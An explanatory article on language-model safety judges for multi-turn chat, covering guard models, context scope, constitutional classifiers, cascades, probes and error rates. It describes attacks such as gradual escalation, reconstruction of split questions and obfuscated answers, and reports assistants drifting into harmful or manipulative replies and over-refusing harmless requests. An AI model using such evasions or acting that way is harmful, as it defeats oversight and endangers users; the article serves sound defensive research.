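# Language models as judges of harmful requests in multi-turn dialogue: rubrics, staged checks and the effect of conversation history

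## What a safety judge decides and what it is shown

A safety judge is a language model that reads text and a written policy, then decides whether the text breaks the policy. Companies that run chatbots use judges to detect requests for help with violence, fraud or weapons, and replies that provide it. The chatbot has usually been trained to refuse these requests, and the judge is a backup for when that training fails. In many systems, the judge's decision determines whether the user gets an answer.

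Automated moderation predates chatbots and was developed for posts and comments, which a filter can mostly classify one at a time. In a conversation, the meaning of a message can depend on what the user wrote earlier. Anyone who builds a judge for chat therefore has to choose how much of the conversation to show the judge and what to ask about it.

Judges also run at different times. One that runs before the reply has the user's new message but no answer to it, and can stop the chatbot from answering. One that runs during or after the reply can also use the text written so far, and can withhold it. An offline judge reviews stored conversations, so it can't prevent harm in them, but its findings may lead the company to close the user's account. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes both real-time classifiers, each for one type of harm, and later monitoring that summarizes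 many interactions to find abuse visible only in aggregate. Anthropic sometimes responds to a flag by adding instructions that steer the chatbot's next answer, rather than blocking it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an arrangement between real-time and offline judging, in which the conversation continues while a slow judge works and the company intervenes late if necessary.

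Researchers use the same models as safeguards in some experiments and to measure how often a chatbot gives harmful answers in others.

### Guard models and prompted models

Some judges are guard models, which developers fine-tune on labelled examples to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Others are general-purpose models that are given a policy in the prompt.

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, December 2023) introduced an early and much-copied guard model from Meta. The team fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2 model on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The model's input contains a list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction saying whether to classify the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation, and the required output format. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the violated categories. The probability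 it assigns to that first word also serves as a score. To make the verdict depend on the list, the team sometimes deleted the category that a training example violated and relabelled the example as safe. The input can include a conversation of many turns, but the model was trained only on single exchanges, because the team kept just the first human prompt of each source conversation and generated one reply to it.

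OpenAI distinguishes the two kinds of judge by how they get the policy. A traditional classifier infers it from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy means training the classifier again. A model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI fine-tuned to follow whatever policy a developer supplies, takes the policy as input when it makes a decision. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) puts Llama Guard among the "prebaked" models with fixed definitions of harm. This is a little unfair, since Llama Guard does take its categories from the input, but rewriting them changed its results only slightly. On OpenAI's moderation test set, its score (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.837 with no adaptation to 0.847 with OpenAI's categories and 0.872 with a few examples added.

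Neither general models nor guard models are better in every case. According to *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), general models are flexible and can explain their verdicts, but those verdicts are sensitive to the wording of the prompt, while guard models cost less to run but may misjudge a reply that mixes refusal with unsafe help. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat its policy-reading model. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to detect failures such as manipulation and control in AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend or partner. It scored 68.3 out of 100, about 31 points ahead of the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model with a matching policy in its prompt. The training examples came from the team's own benchmark, which probably accounts for some of the gap.

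### Three questions that look like one

Calling a conversation unsafe can mean that the user's request is harmful, that the assistant's reply is harmful, or that the reply did what the user asked. These three judgments differ more often than one might expect.

Inan and colleagues illustrate their input format with a harmless question that gets a harmful answer. A user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant recommends stealing one from a zoo. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks how to kill a Python process, meaning a running computer program. One assistant explains how, and another declines to give instructions for acts of violence. Both replies are harmless, so a judge that checks only for response harm passes both and misses the unnecessary refusal. For this reason, Rao and colleagues trained their guard model on prompt harm, response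 harm and refusal as separate tasks.

Compliance can also be hard to judge. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on replies that open with a refusal and then carry out the harmful task, and found that many classifiers from earlier work were unreliable on such simple but unusual cases.

People agree more on whether a reply refused than on whether a prompt or response is harmful. Three annotators labelled each item in the WildGuard test set, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.72 on refusal, 0.55 on prompt harm and 0.50 on response harm. Refusal is usually clear from the text, but judging harm requires considering consequences and purposes. A judge of harmful requests faces the same difficulty, and the human labels it relies on reflect it. Some policies split the request question further, with one label for what the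 text contains and another for what the user wants to achieve.

### How much of the conversation the judge reads

Suppose a user's latest message is "How do I get into her account?" In one conversation, the user began by explaining that their mother had died and that they were settling her estate. In another, the user began by angrily describing a former partner who had cut off contact. Both conversations continue with four routine exchanges (each a user message and the assistant's reply) about phone contracts and formal letters before the user asks the question.

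The part of the conversation that the judge reads is its context scope. The common choices fare as follows.

| Context scope | What the judge has in front of it | Can it tell the two users apart? |
|---|---|---|
| Last message | Seven words | No |
| Last exchange | The question and the assistant's reply | Only if the reply mentions the mother or the partner |
| Last *k* turns | The question and some recent turns | Only if *k* reaches back past the phone contracts |
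| Full transcript | Everything | Yes |
| Summary | Another model's account of the conversation | Only if the summary kept the opening |

If two conversations end in the same message, a judge shown only that message receives identical inputs. Any consistent judge must then return the same verdict on both, so if the right verdicts differ, it gets one wrong, however capable it is. Showing the judge the last exchange can help, because the assistant has read the whole conversation and its reply may reflect it. If the reply offers condolences and then explains executors' paperwork, the judge can infer that the user is settling an estate. A generic list of account-recovery steps reveals nothing about the earlier conversation, which the judge would need to decide whether the list is harmful.

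A safety judge can catch more attacks when it reads a reply together with the message that prompted it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes replacing separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the output in light of the input. Some attacks had worked because the input and output each looked harmless on their own. In tests with human attackers, the combined classifier cut successful attacks by more than half but used 50% more computation.

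The full transcript helps distinguish the two users but doesn't establish what either of them intends. One user may have invented the estate, and the angry user may be asking about a shared phone bill. The policy must still specify how the judge should use this evidence. A designer also has to distinguish the text the judge reads from the text it judges. In *TRACE* (2026), an adapted prompt for Llama Guard 3 supplies the whole conversation but asks for a verdict on the last message only. The prompt warns that a message which looks benign alone is unsafe if the conversation is steering toward harm. That warning fits the case of the former partner, but the estate case calls for the opposite reminder, that history can clear a message which looks suspicious by itself.

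Human readers change their verdicts with context. CASE-Bench, a test set that *Useless but Safe?* (2026) describes and reuses, pairs each of 450 queries with one safe and one unsafe context and has 21 annotators label every pairing. *Useless but Safe?* dropped four of the 45 harm categories as unsuitable for studying context. In one of them, crimes involving children, annotators called every query unsafe whatever the context. In the other three, including evasion of law enforcement, the labels did not shift significantly. The last message may therefore be enough to judge some requests, but these appear to be the minority.

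### Gradual escalation

The estate example depends on a single fact near the start. In gradual escalation, the evidence is the direction of the whole conversation. The user opens with something unobjectionable, each message goes a little beyond what the assistant has already accepted, and the final request is one the assistant would have refused at the outset. Not every such user has a plan; some become more distressed or angry as they write. Either way, a judge that reads messages one at a time may find nothing to flag in any of them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* states that some risks in ChatGPT become clear only from a pattern within a long conversation or across several. The company's follow-up, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), describes safety updates meant to detect cues that emerge over time.

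*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, September 2026) examines how sustained pressure affects the assistant. The researchers tested three open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B) on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply as safe or unsafe. Depth counts messages from both sides after the opening prompt, so depth 11 is the assistant's sixth reply and depth 101 its fifty-first. For short conversations, the researchers generated two alternative messages at every step, for both the user and the assistant, and scored every reply in the resulting tree. They repeated this with ten random seeds. For long conversations, they sampled 2,500 for each pairing of model and request.

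At the first reply, between 85% and 100% of answers were safe, depending on the model and the request. The range fell to 38–61% at depth 11 and 15–44% at depth 101. At depth 101, all three models answered the medical request safely less often (28%, 22% and 15%) than the weapons request (38%, 44% and 36%).

As the long conversations went on, Llama Guard 4 labelled more of the simulated user's messages as safe, even while the assistant's replies got worse. A judge shown only the latest user message would therefore have rated the conversation as getting safer. Salmani and Lewis caution that a message that looks safe may still pursue the old goal indirectly.

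The study tested assistants rather than judges, so it shows that harmful replies can accumulate late in a conversation but not whether a judge with the full transcript would catch them. Llama Guard 4 alone assessed the replies, with no human labels to check it against. If a hostile history makes that model stricter, some of the measured decline comes from its strictness rather than from the assistants' replies. The study also used only two requests, far too few to establish how common the decline is.

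CompanionSafe found a similar pattern with newer models and a different judge, Claude Sonnet 5, whose labels agreed closely with human ones (kappa 0.95). Across ten models, the share of conversations containing the targeted harm rose from 9.8% at one turn to 28.1% at seven. The best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, went from 1.2% to 5.4%, and the worst, Qwen3-32B, from 23.0% to 57.9%. Some of this rise occurs because a conversation with seven replies has seven chances to go wrong. Salmani and Lewis scored each depth separately, so this does not explain the decline they found. Still, in 84% of CompanionSafe's unsafe seven-turn conversations, the first unsafe reply came after the first turn.

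### Test material and measures

Much of the evidence on judges comes from three datasets. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) released MHJ, which contains 2,912 human-written prompts from 537 multi-turn jailbreaks (conversations that got a model past its refusals), with the model's replies removed. WildChat (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million real conversations with ChatGPT, of which roughly 41% have more than one turn and 3.7% have more than ten. A larger WildChat release runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in its later traffic and uses only conversations from before September 2024. HarmBench lists 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, that researchers try to elicit from models.

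MHJ contains only attacks, so it can be used to measure a judge's recall (the share of harmful cases it flags) but not its false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases it flags). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Many papers combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high.

When a judge returns a score, someone must choose the threshold above which a case counts as harmful. Lowering the threshold increases recall but also false positives. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. A judge that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" provides no scores for such a ranking. Inan and colleagues had a similar problem with GPT-4, which gave them no probability score, so they used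 precision, recall and F1 for that comparison.

Precision depends on how common harm is, so it can't be calculated from recall and the false-positive rate alone. If 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, a judge with 78% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 78 of the harmful conversations and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Its precision is 78 / (78 + 999), or about 7%. On a test set split evenly between harmful and harmless cases, the same judge would have a precision of nearly 99%.

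Better recall barely improves precision. A judge that caught all 100 harmful conversations, with the same false-positive rate, would have a precision of 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% while keeping recall at 78% would raise precision to 44%.

The figure of one in 1,000 is only an illustration, and real base rates are hard to measure because someone has to detect harm before counting it. Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity classifiers over WildChat. One flagged 8.1% of user turns and the other 6.1%, but both flagged only 3.7%. Most of the flagged content was sexual, so these rates are weak evidence of how many users want help hurting someone. If serious requests are about as rare as in the example, an operator who blocked every flagged conversation would turn away about 13 harmless users for each harmful one. This is a strong reason to send flagged conversations to a more careful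 judge before acting on them.

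## How the checks are arranged before the final verdict

In a cascade, a check that uses little compute screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a more careful judge that uses more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images. That system's first layer used little compute to reject most of the negatives, leaving the heavier computation for ambiguous cases.

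### One conversation, from screen to action

In the earlier example, a user wrote angrily about a former partner, moved on to phone contracts and formal letters, and then asked "How do I get into her account?" Details vary by company, but a staged system might handle that question as follows.

Every message first goes through a screen, which has to use little compute because it runs so often. The screen is therefore often a small model that reads only the newest message. A seven-word message about getting into someone else's account might get a middling score. The operator sets a low threshold for sending messages to a second check, because a harmless message sent on only gets checked again, while a harmful message that the screen clears gets no further review.

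A closer check then reads the question together with the conversation and applies a constitution, a written set of rules, exclusions and examples that defines what counts as harmful. The rules might forbid help with entering someone else's account without permission, and allow help for executors and for people locked out of their own accounts. The angry opening of the conversation suggests that the first rule applies. The check returns a score and probably a category, such as privacy.

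In the simplest arrangement, the closer check also determines the final verdict by comparing its score with a threshold. Other systems use fixed rules to combine scores from several checks or for several categories of harm. These rules use only the scores, so they can't recover anything the earlier checks missed in the conversation.

Depending on the verdict, the system can let the chatbot answer, block the answer, queue the conversation for a human reviewer, or offer support, such as a crisis line number. If this user had also written about wanting to die, the system should still refuse the account question, but a refusal alone would be a poor response.

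A correct verdict can also fail to take effect. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a test of Anthropic's safeguards in which an error in the software around the classifier let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged a reply. Because of this error, one participant's report looked at first like a complete break of the safeguards.

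### Training a classifier from a constitution

A developer can use a constitution to generate training examples for a classifier, which then runs without the document. Alternatively, the developer can put the constitution in the judge's prompt, so that the judge reads it for every decision.

Sharma and colleagues generated training data from a constitution that lists what the classifier should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Without the harmless list, a classifier could easily learn to treat all chemistry as suspect.

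A language model not trained to refuse wrote requests in these categories, then harmful and harmless replies to them. The team translated and paraphrased the results, applied known jailbreaks to them, and prompted a model to invent new attacks, some many turns long. After adding harmless examples from other sources, they fine-tuned two classifiers. The input classifier reads what the user sends. The output classifier reads only the reply, and after every token it estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system cuts the reply off.

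About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking the first version of the classifiers. None of their 113 reports answered all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the classifiers also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made this version unusable.

The team then expanded the harmless list, reset the thresholds and switched to a smaller base model. The new classifiers covered only chemical weapons. With them, the system blocked 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. They raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. The human attackers spent their thousands of hours on the earlier classifiers and never tested this second version, which is the one with the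 tolerable refusal rate.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open guard model that the company Astroware AI trained by a similar method, but with much more work on harmless requests. Its constitution has 46 files, 29 on kinds of harm and 17 on everyday subjects such as programming and health, with 2,940 subcategories in total. Harmful subcategories list words that harmful and legitimate requests share, and the legitimate uses that a classifier is most likely to mistake for harmful ones. For arson, the words include "accelerant" and "ignition point", and the legitimate uses include fire investigation. A language model then writes a harmful request and a harmless one together, with the same vocabulary but different purposes, so that a classifier trained on such pairs can't tell them apart just by spotting a word like "accelerant".

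Of HaloGuard's 1.26 million examples, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a specific harm, and the rest are ordinary requests. Each file has a risk tier that controls how much legitimate use the harmless examples cover. This range is narrow for chemical weapons and broad for drugs and fraud. The tiers affect the training data but not the output format. The finished model returns a verdict and a category. The thousands of subcategories are left out of the output and used to find gaps in the data.

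The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, averages an F1 of 90.9 out of 100 on seven sets of test prompts. It wrongly flags 4.3% of the harmless prompts and misses 9.5% of the harmful ones, although Astroware's own review attributes most of the apparent misses to wrong labels in the tests. That false-positive rate would be high for a final judge but is acceptable for a screen, which is how Astroware intends the model to be used. HaloGuard reads the user's prompt but not the reply. Its twin training prompts also differ in purpose within the prompt, whereas the former partner's case depends on something the user wrote at the start of the conversation.

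### Reading the policy at the moment of judgment

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about each case before answering, is the best-known model for the other use of a constitution.

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), for example, tests the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard with a system prompt written following OpenAI's guide. The prompt assigns the model the role of a safety classifier, sets out a policy with Llama Guard's 14 hazard categories and definitions, and asks whether the user's messages violate it. A sample answer in the prompt includes a one-sentence rationale. gpt-oss-safeguard protected against jailbreaks better than Llama Guard, but on average did worse than the paper's own method, which trains the chatbot to draft an answer and check it before replying. Llama Guard also graded the results, which makes the comparison between the two judges less reliable.

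The main attraction of this approach is that the policy can be changed quickly. If the judge is blocking executors, an operator can add an exception without retraining anything. A written policy also gives the judge a rule to cite. A trained classifier's constitution describes what its developers intended it to learn, but they can find out what it actually learned only by testing it.

Prompted classifiers take more computation to run than fine-tuned ones and, in the one direct comparison, by Sharma and colleagues, were less accurate. The team prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the classifier in three ways: with instructions alone, with step-by-step reasoning, and with 32 examples from the training data. The fine-tuned classifiers stopped more jailbreaks than any of these, added fewer refusals and cost less to run. Some of the cost difference comes from model size, since the team fine-tuned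 the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The comparison also predates gpt-oss-safeguard and is weak evidence against it.

A single pipeline can combine a trained classifier with a judge that reads the policy. The classifier suits the initial screen, where the volume is high and the rules seldom change, and the judge suits the smaller number of cases that the screen passes on.

### Why the reply needs its conversation

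*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited the fact that Anthropic's classifiers checked inputs and outputs separately. In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a harmful question into fragments, for example across the functions of a computer program, and asks the chatbot to put it together, so the input classifier receives only harmless-looking pieces. In an obfuscation attack, the user tells the chatbot to disguise its answer, for example by referring to chemicals as food flavourings, so the output classifier receives something like a recipe.

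Such disguises make the chatbot less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two of these attacks. The gap between the two attacks worried the team because it suggests someone could find a disguise that weakens the chatbot less.

The combined classifier mentioned earlier, called an exchange classifier, first scores the prompt alone, then scores the reply in batches of tokens as the chatbot writes it. Both scores are based partly on the preceding conversation. The classifier needed no special training because the existing input classifier worked well in this role.

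Anthropic's claim that this change cut successful attacks by more than half rests on small numbers. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Red-teamers, the people hired to attack the system, found 13 in 695,000 queries against the old design and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four, so the drop to two could be chance. The evidence is stronger if the two later systems are included, since both also judge whole exchanges.

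| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade of exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Internal probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

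Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries. The comparison is rough because the team changed the target questions and the payment scheme, and the systems protected different chatbots.

### Making the cascade cheap

To reduce the compute needed for the exchange classifier, the team put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller one uses about a third as much compute and screens every exchange. It passes roughly 10% of traffic to the larger one, which decides whether to block. Total compute fell by a factor of 5.4, but a newer model and a more efficient pipeline account for a factor of three, so screening itself reduced compute by less than a factor of two.

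The screen now used about 77% of the total compute, so sending fewer cases to the second stage could save little more. The team needed a screen that added almost no compute, and found that it could use the chatbot's own internal computations.

As a chatbot processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. The score at token *t* is *z*ₜ = *w* · *a*ₜ + *b*, where *a*ₜ holds the activations, *w* the weights and *b* a constant. The chatbot already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 extra operations per token for a model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token.

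The usual choices of context scope don't quite apply to a probe, because its input is activations rather than text. The activations at each token depend on the conversation before it, so a probe can in principle draw on the full transcript without the text being processed again. It is unclear whether a cue from early in a very long conversation remains detectable in the activations. The team's main analysis of probes cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens.

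Training the probe raised a difficulty because the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to score every token. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless words and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for the shared opening, since half the examples with that opening are labelled harmful.

To avoid this, the team weighted each token's error in proportion to exp(*z*ₜ), so that tokens with high harm scores count most. The probe can then rate the harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty. The weighting heavily penalizes a confident alarm in a harmless exchange, which makes sense because one alarm can end the reply. The team also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not set off the alarm.

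In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used in training, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. This nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless science questions. The external classifiers' scores were closer to each other than to the probe's, so averaging the probe with a classifier worked better than averaging two classifiers. The mixing weights were chosen on the same test data, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

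In the final system, the probe runs on every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to the Haiku classifier. For those, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, both taken before conversion to probabilities. The probe's score therefore still affects the final verdict, unlike in a cascade where the second judge decides without using the first one's score.

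Anthropic ran this system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, which was fewer than one in 100 of the escalated cases. It used about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper. But their version of the older two-classifier design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement probably came from other changes, such as different thresholds.

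The refusal rate limits how many harmless users the system can turn away, but it does not measure how many harmful requests get through. The only evidence for that comes from deliberate attacks. In an estimated 1,736 hours, red-teamers found no method that extracted detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system. They had found none against the earlier two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

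### Screening for a topic

Anthropic's screen checks for signs of an attack, whereas OpenAI's checks whether content is related to biology. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of this first tier as "a fast, topical classifier model". Biology-related content then goes to a reasoning monitor, a language model that works through the case before giving a verdict.

Recognizing biology is easier than recognizing malice because it doesn't require inferring the user's intent. To avoid the screen, an attacker has to hide the subject as well as the purpose. However, the screen also sends a student's question about cell division to the monitor that uses more compute, so compute use grows with the number of harmless biology questions. The method also depends on the harm having a distinctive subject. The question about the former partner's account is about passwords, and almost everyone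 who asks about passwords is harmless.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another safeguard, safety context, which combines warning signs from separate conversations. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more often when the system has flagged a user as potentially high risk, so an earlier flag can affect how the model treats the next request.

The card's jailbreak tests exclude the production classifiers to measure the chatbot alone. OpenAI likewise disabled its biology filters for SecureBio, an outside tester that wanted to probe what the model could do without them (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*). Those results therefore can't establish how accurate the monitor is.

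### Several categories, one action

Most operators care about more than one kind of harm. A judge can check ten categories in one call or in ten separate calls. Separate calls keep each prompt short and let a team change the fraud rules without affecting the self-harm verdicts. But the judge then has to process the conversation ten times, and each extra check is another chance for a false alarm.

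*RSafe* (2025) uses a single call. Its guard model receives the text and all the active policies (18 default categories or a set the operator supplies) and returns its reasoning with a verdict of safe or unsafe. This takes little compute, but the verdict alone is a poor basis for deciding how to respond, since messages from a suicidal user and a fraudster can both be labelled unsafe. HaloGuard also returns a category and a confidence level, so an application can block a clear case of computer crime and send a doubtful request for professional advice to a human reviewer.

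It's also possible to ask several questions in one call and keep the answers separate. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, reproduce a published set of this kind from TypeSafe AI, a company whose judge returns probabilities instead of text. Four yes/no questions ask whether the message

- tries to bypass or expose the assistant's instructions (jailbreak),
- seeks help with physical harm or breaking the law (harmful request),
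- asks for a personal medical decision (medical advice),
- suggests that the sender may be considering self-harm (self-harm).

The fifth question is how much harm could result if the assistant complied, on a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The judge assigns a probability to each level, and the severity score is the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities. For example, 60% on level 2 and 40% on level 3 gives a score of 2.4.

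Fixed rules then convert the five numbers into an action. A probability of 0.70 or more triggers the category's own action: block for jailbreaks and harmful requests, review for medical advice, and support for self-harm. A probability from 0.35 up to 0.70 triggers review in any category. If the result is review and severity is at least 2, the system blocks instead. When categories call for different actions, the order of priority is support, block, review, pass.

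The following cases use invented scores to show how the rules work.

| Message | Highest category scores | Severity | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school chemistry question | Harmful request 0.10 | 0.2 | Pass |
| Getting into a former partner's account | Harmful request 0.55 | 1.6 | Review |
| The same question with a hint of revenge | Harmful request 0.65 | 2.2 | Block |
| Request for help with violence from someone who also mentions suicide | Harmful request 0.85, self-harm 0.80 | 2.7 | Support |
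| Dangerous request with an unclear hint of self-harm | Self-harm 0.60 | 2.1 | Block |

Severity has no effect unless a category score has already reached 0.35. The system therefore passes a message that none of the four questions covers, even at severity 3.

Putting support first ensures that a person in crisis gets help even when their message would otherwise be blocked. Because the support response replaces the block, it must also withhold the dangerous assistance. In the fourth case, giving a crisis line and then answering the violent request would be worse than simply refusing.

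The last case shows a weakness in the published rules. Self-harm takes precedence only once its probability reaches 0.70. Below that, the system treats it as an ordinary review, and high severity turns the review into a block. If a user hints at suicide and asks for something dangerous, and the judge puts the probability of self-harm at 0.60, the user could get a refusal with no offer of support. An operator could fix this by exempting self-harm from the severity rule or by lowering the threshold for support.

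## How errors add up across stages and turns

A two-stage cascade flags a conversation only if the screen sends it on and the final judge then flags it. Its overall recall is therefore the screen's recall multiplied by the final judge's recall on the harmful conversations that reach it. Its false positive rate is likewise the share of harmless conversations that the screen sends on multiplied by the share of those that the final judge flags.

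Suppose a service handles one million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. The screen has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The final judge has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% on the conversations it receives.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Sent on by the screen | 950 | 49,950 |
| Flagged by the final judge | 855 | 999 |

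The final judge reads 50,900 conversations, about 5% of the traffic. The system catches 85.5% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, so its precision is 855 / (855 + 999), or 46%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) calculates that a single check with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 8.3% at the same base rate.

A check's likelihood ratio is its recall divided by its false-positive rate, and a two-stage cascade multiplies the ratios of its stages, as Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Security*. Here the first stage has 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, for a ratio of 19. The second has 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, for a ratio of 45. The product is 855, so when both stages flag a conversation, the odds that it is harmful rise from 1 to 999 to 855 to 999.

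The cascade misses 145 harmful conversations, 50 at the screen and 95 at the final judge. Even a perfect final judge would catch only 950, because the screen would still miss 50.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

The final judge's 90% and 2% apply only to the conversations that the screen sends on. A developer can't get these figures by testing the judge on ordinary traffic, because the harmless conversations that the screen sends on are the ones that look suspicious, and a second model may well flag them too.

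If the developer did measure the 2% on all harmless traffic, the number of false flags depends on how the two stages' errors overlap. If the stages err independently, the cascade still produces 999 false flags. If the screen sends on every harmless conversation that the judge would flag, the cascade produces 19,980, because the screen removes none of the judge's false positives. Recall varies much less. If the judge catches 90% of all harmful conversations, the cascade catches 85% when the two stages miss different conversations, and 90% when the judge also misses everything the screen misses.

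Noumi and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a second stage disappears as the two stages' errors become correlated. Some correlation is probably unavoidable, because some cases are hard for any judge. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured which attacks got past each of seven safeguards. Among pairs of safeguards that did not include a guard classifier, controlling for how easily the unprotected chatbot produced each harmful behaviour removed 71% of the association between failures. Using models from different companies may not help much. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites earlier work in which models from different companies gave the same answer in most of the cases that both got wrong.

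Measuring the assembled system is more reliable than multiplying figures from separate tests. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, combining the safeguards' separately measured rates gave a predicted false-refusal rate of 60%, but the assembled system refused 83% of harmless requests.

### A one-message screen limits a judge that reads everything

A screen that reads only the last message can't distinguish a user settling an estate from one pursuing a former partner if both send the same message. The final judge could distinguish them from the transcript, but only if the screen passes the conversation on. The screen therefore has to pass on both conversations to be sure of passing on the harmful one.

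Screening messages one at a time can greatly reduce recall. Suppose that in 40% of harmful conversations no single message looks worse than an ordinary one, and that the screen sends 5% of these to the next stage, the same share as for harmless conversations. If it sends on 95% of the other harmful conversations, its recall is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 59%, and no final judge can raise the system's recall above that.

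The operator may not notice, because the missing 41% never appear in the final judge's records. One remedy is to send the judge a random sample of the conversations the screen cleared. But if harm is as rare as in the first example, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about four harmful conversations.

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) tested Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small model from Meta that reads only the current prompt. At a threshold that halted 5% of harmless conversations, the model failed to stop 47% to 99% of attacks at the first malicious prompt, depending on the test set. A final judge that saw only what this model flagged could therefore have stopped at most 53% of attacks at that point on the easiest set and about 1% on the hardest.

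A screen that reads only one message does not always miss so many attacks. WildGuard, tested in the same way, missed only 2–12% of the attacks that a language model had written, but about 70% of those built from the human-written prompts in MHJ. Adding the conversation history does not always help, and Llama Guard 3 did worse with it than without it in nine of the 12 comparisons.

*Escalate or Close* (2026) measures the limit in detail for web security. It describes a model that selects website requests for closer examination. Working alone, the model escalated 99% of path-traversal attacks, which try to reach files outside the folders that a site makes public. The researchers then put screens that needed less computation in front of it, each passing on the 20% of traffic it ranked as most suspicious. The system escalated 19% of the same attacks with a screen based on short character or word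 sequences, 79% with a small language model as the screen, and 97% with a set of rules that ranked requests by how unusual they looked. The rules did worse on attacks that bypass a login. They gave 80% of these attacks a score of zero, as they did most harmless traffic, and the system escalated only 29% of all login-bypass attacks.

If the first-stage screen passes more traffic to the main model, the cascade can catch more harmful requests but saves less. *WebOverlay* (2026), a study of software that finds pop-ups covering web pages, tested a cheap image model as the screen. When the screen halved the number of pages sent to the main model, about a third of the real pop-ups were missed. The researchers recommend running the main model on every page and using the cascade only at peak load.

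### A judge that runs at every turn

A judge that checks a conversation after every turn has more chances to catch an attack, but also to flag a harmless user. If it wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless turns, and its errors are independent, the share of harmless conversations with at least one false flag after *T* turns is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ. If *f* is 1%, this share is about 5% after five turns, 18% after 20 and 39% after 50. To keep it down to 1% for 20-turn conversations, the judge could wrongly flag only about one harmless turn in 2,000.

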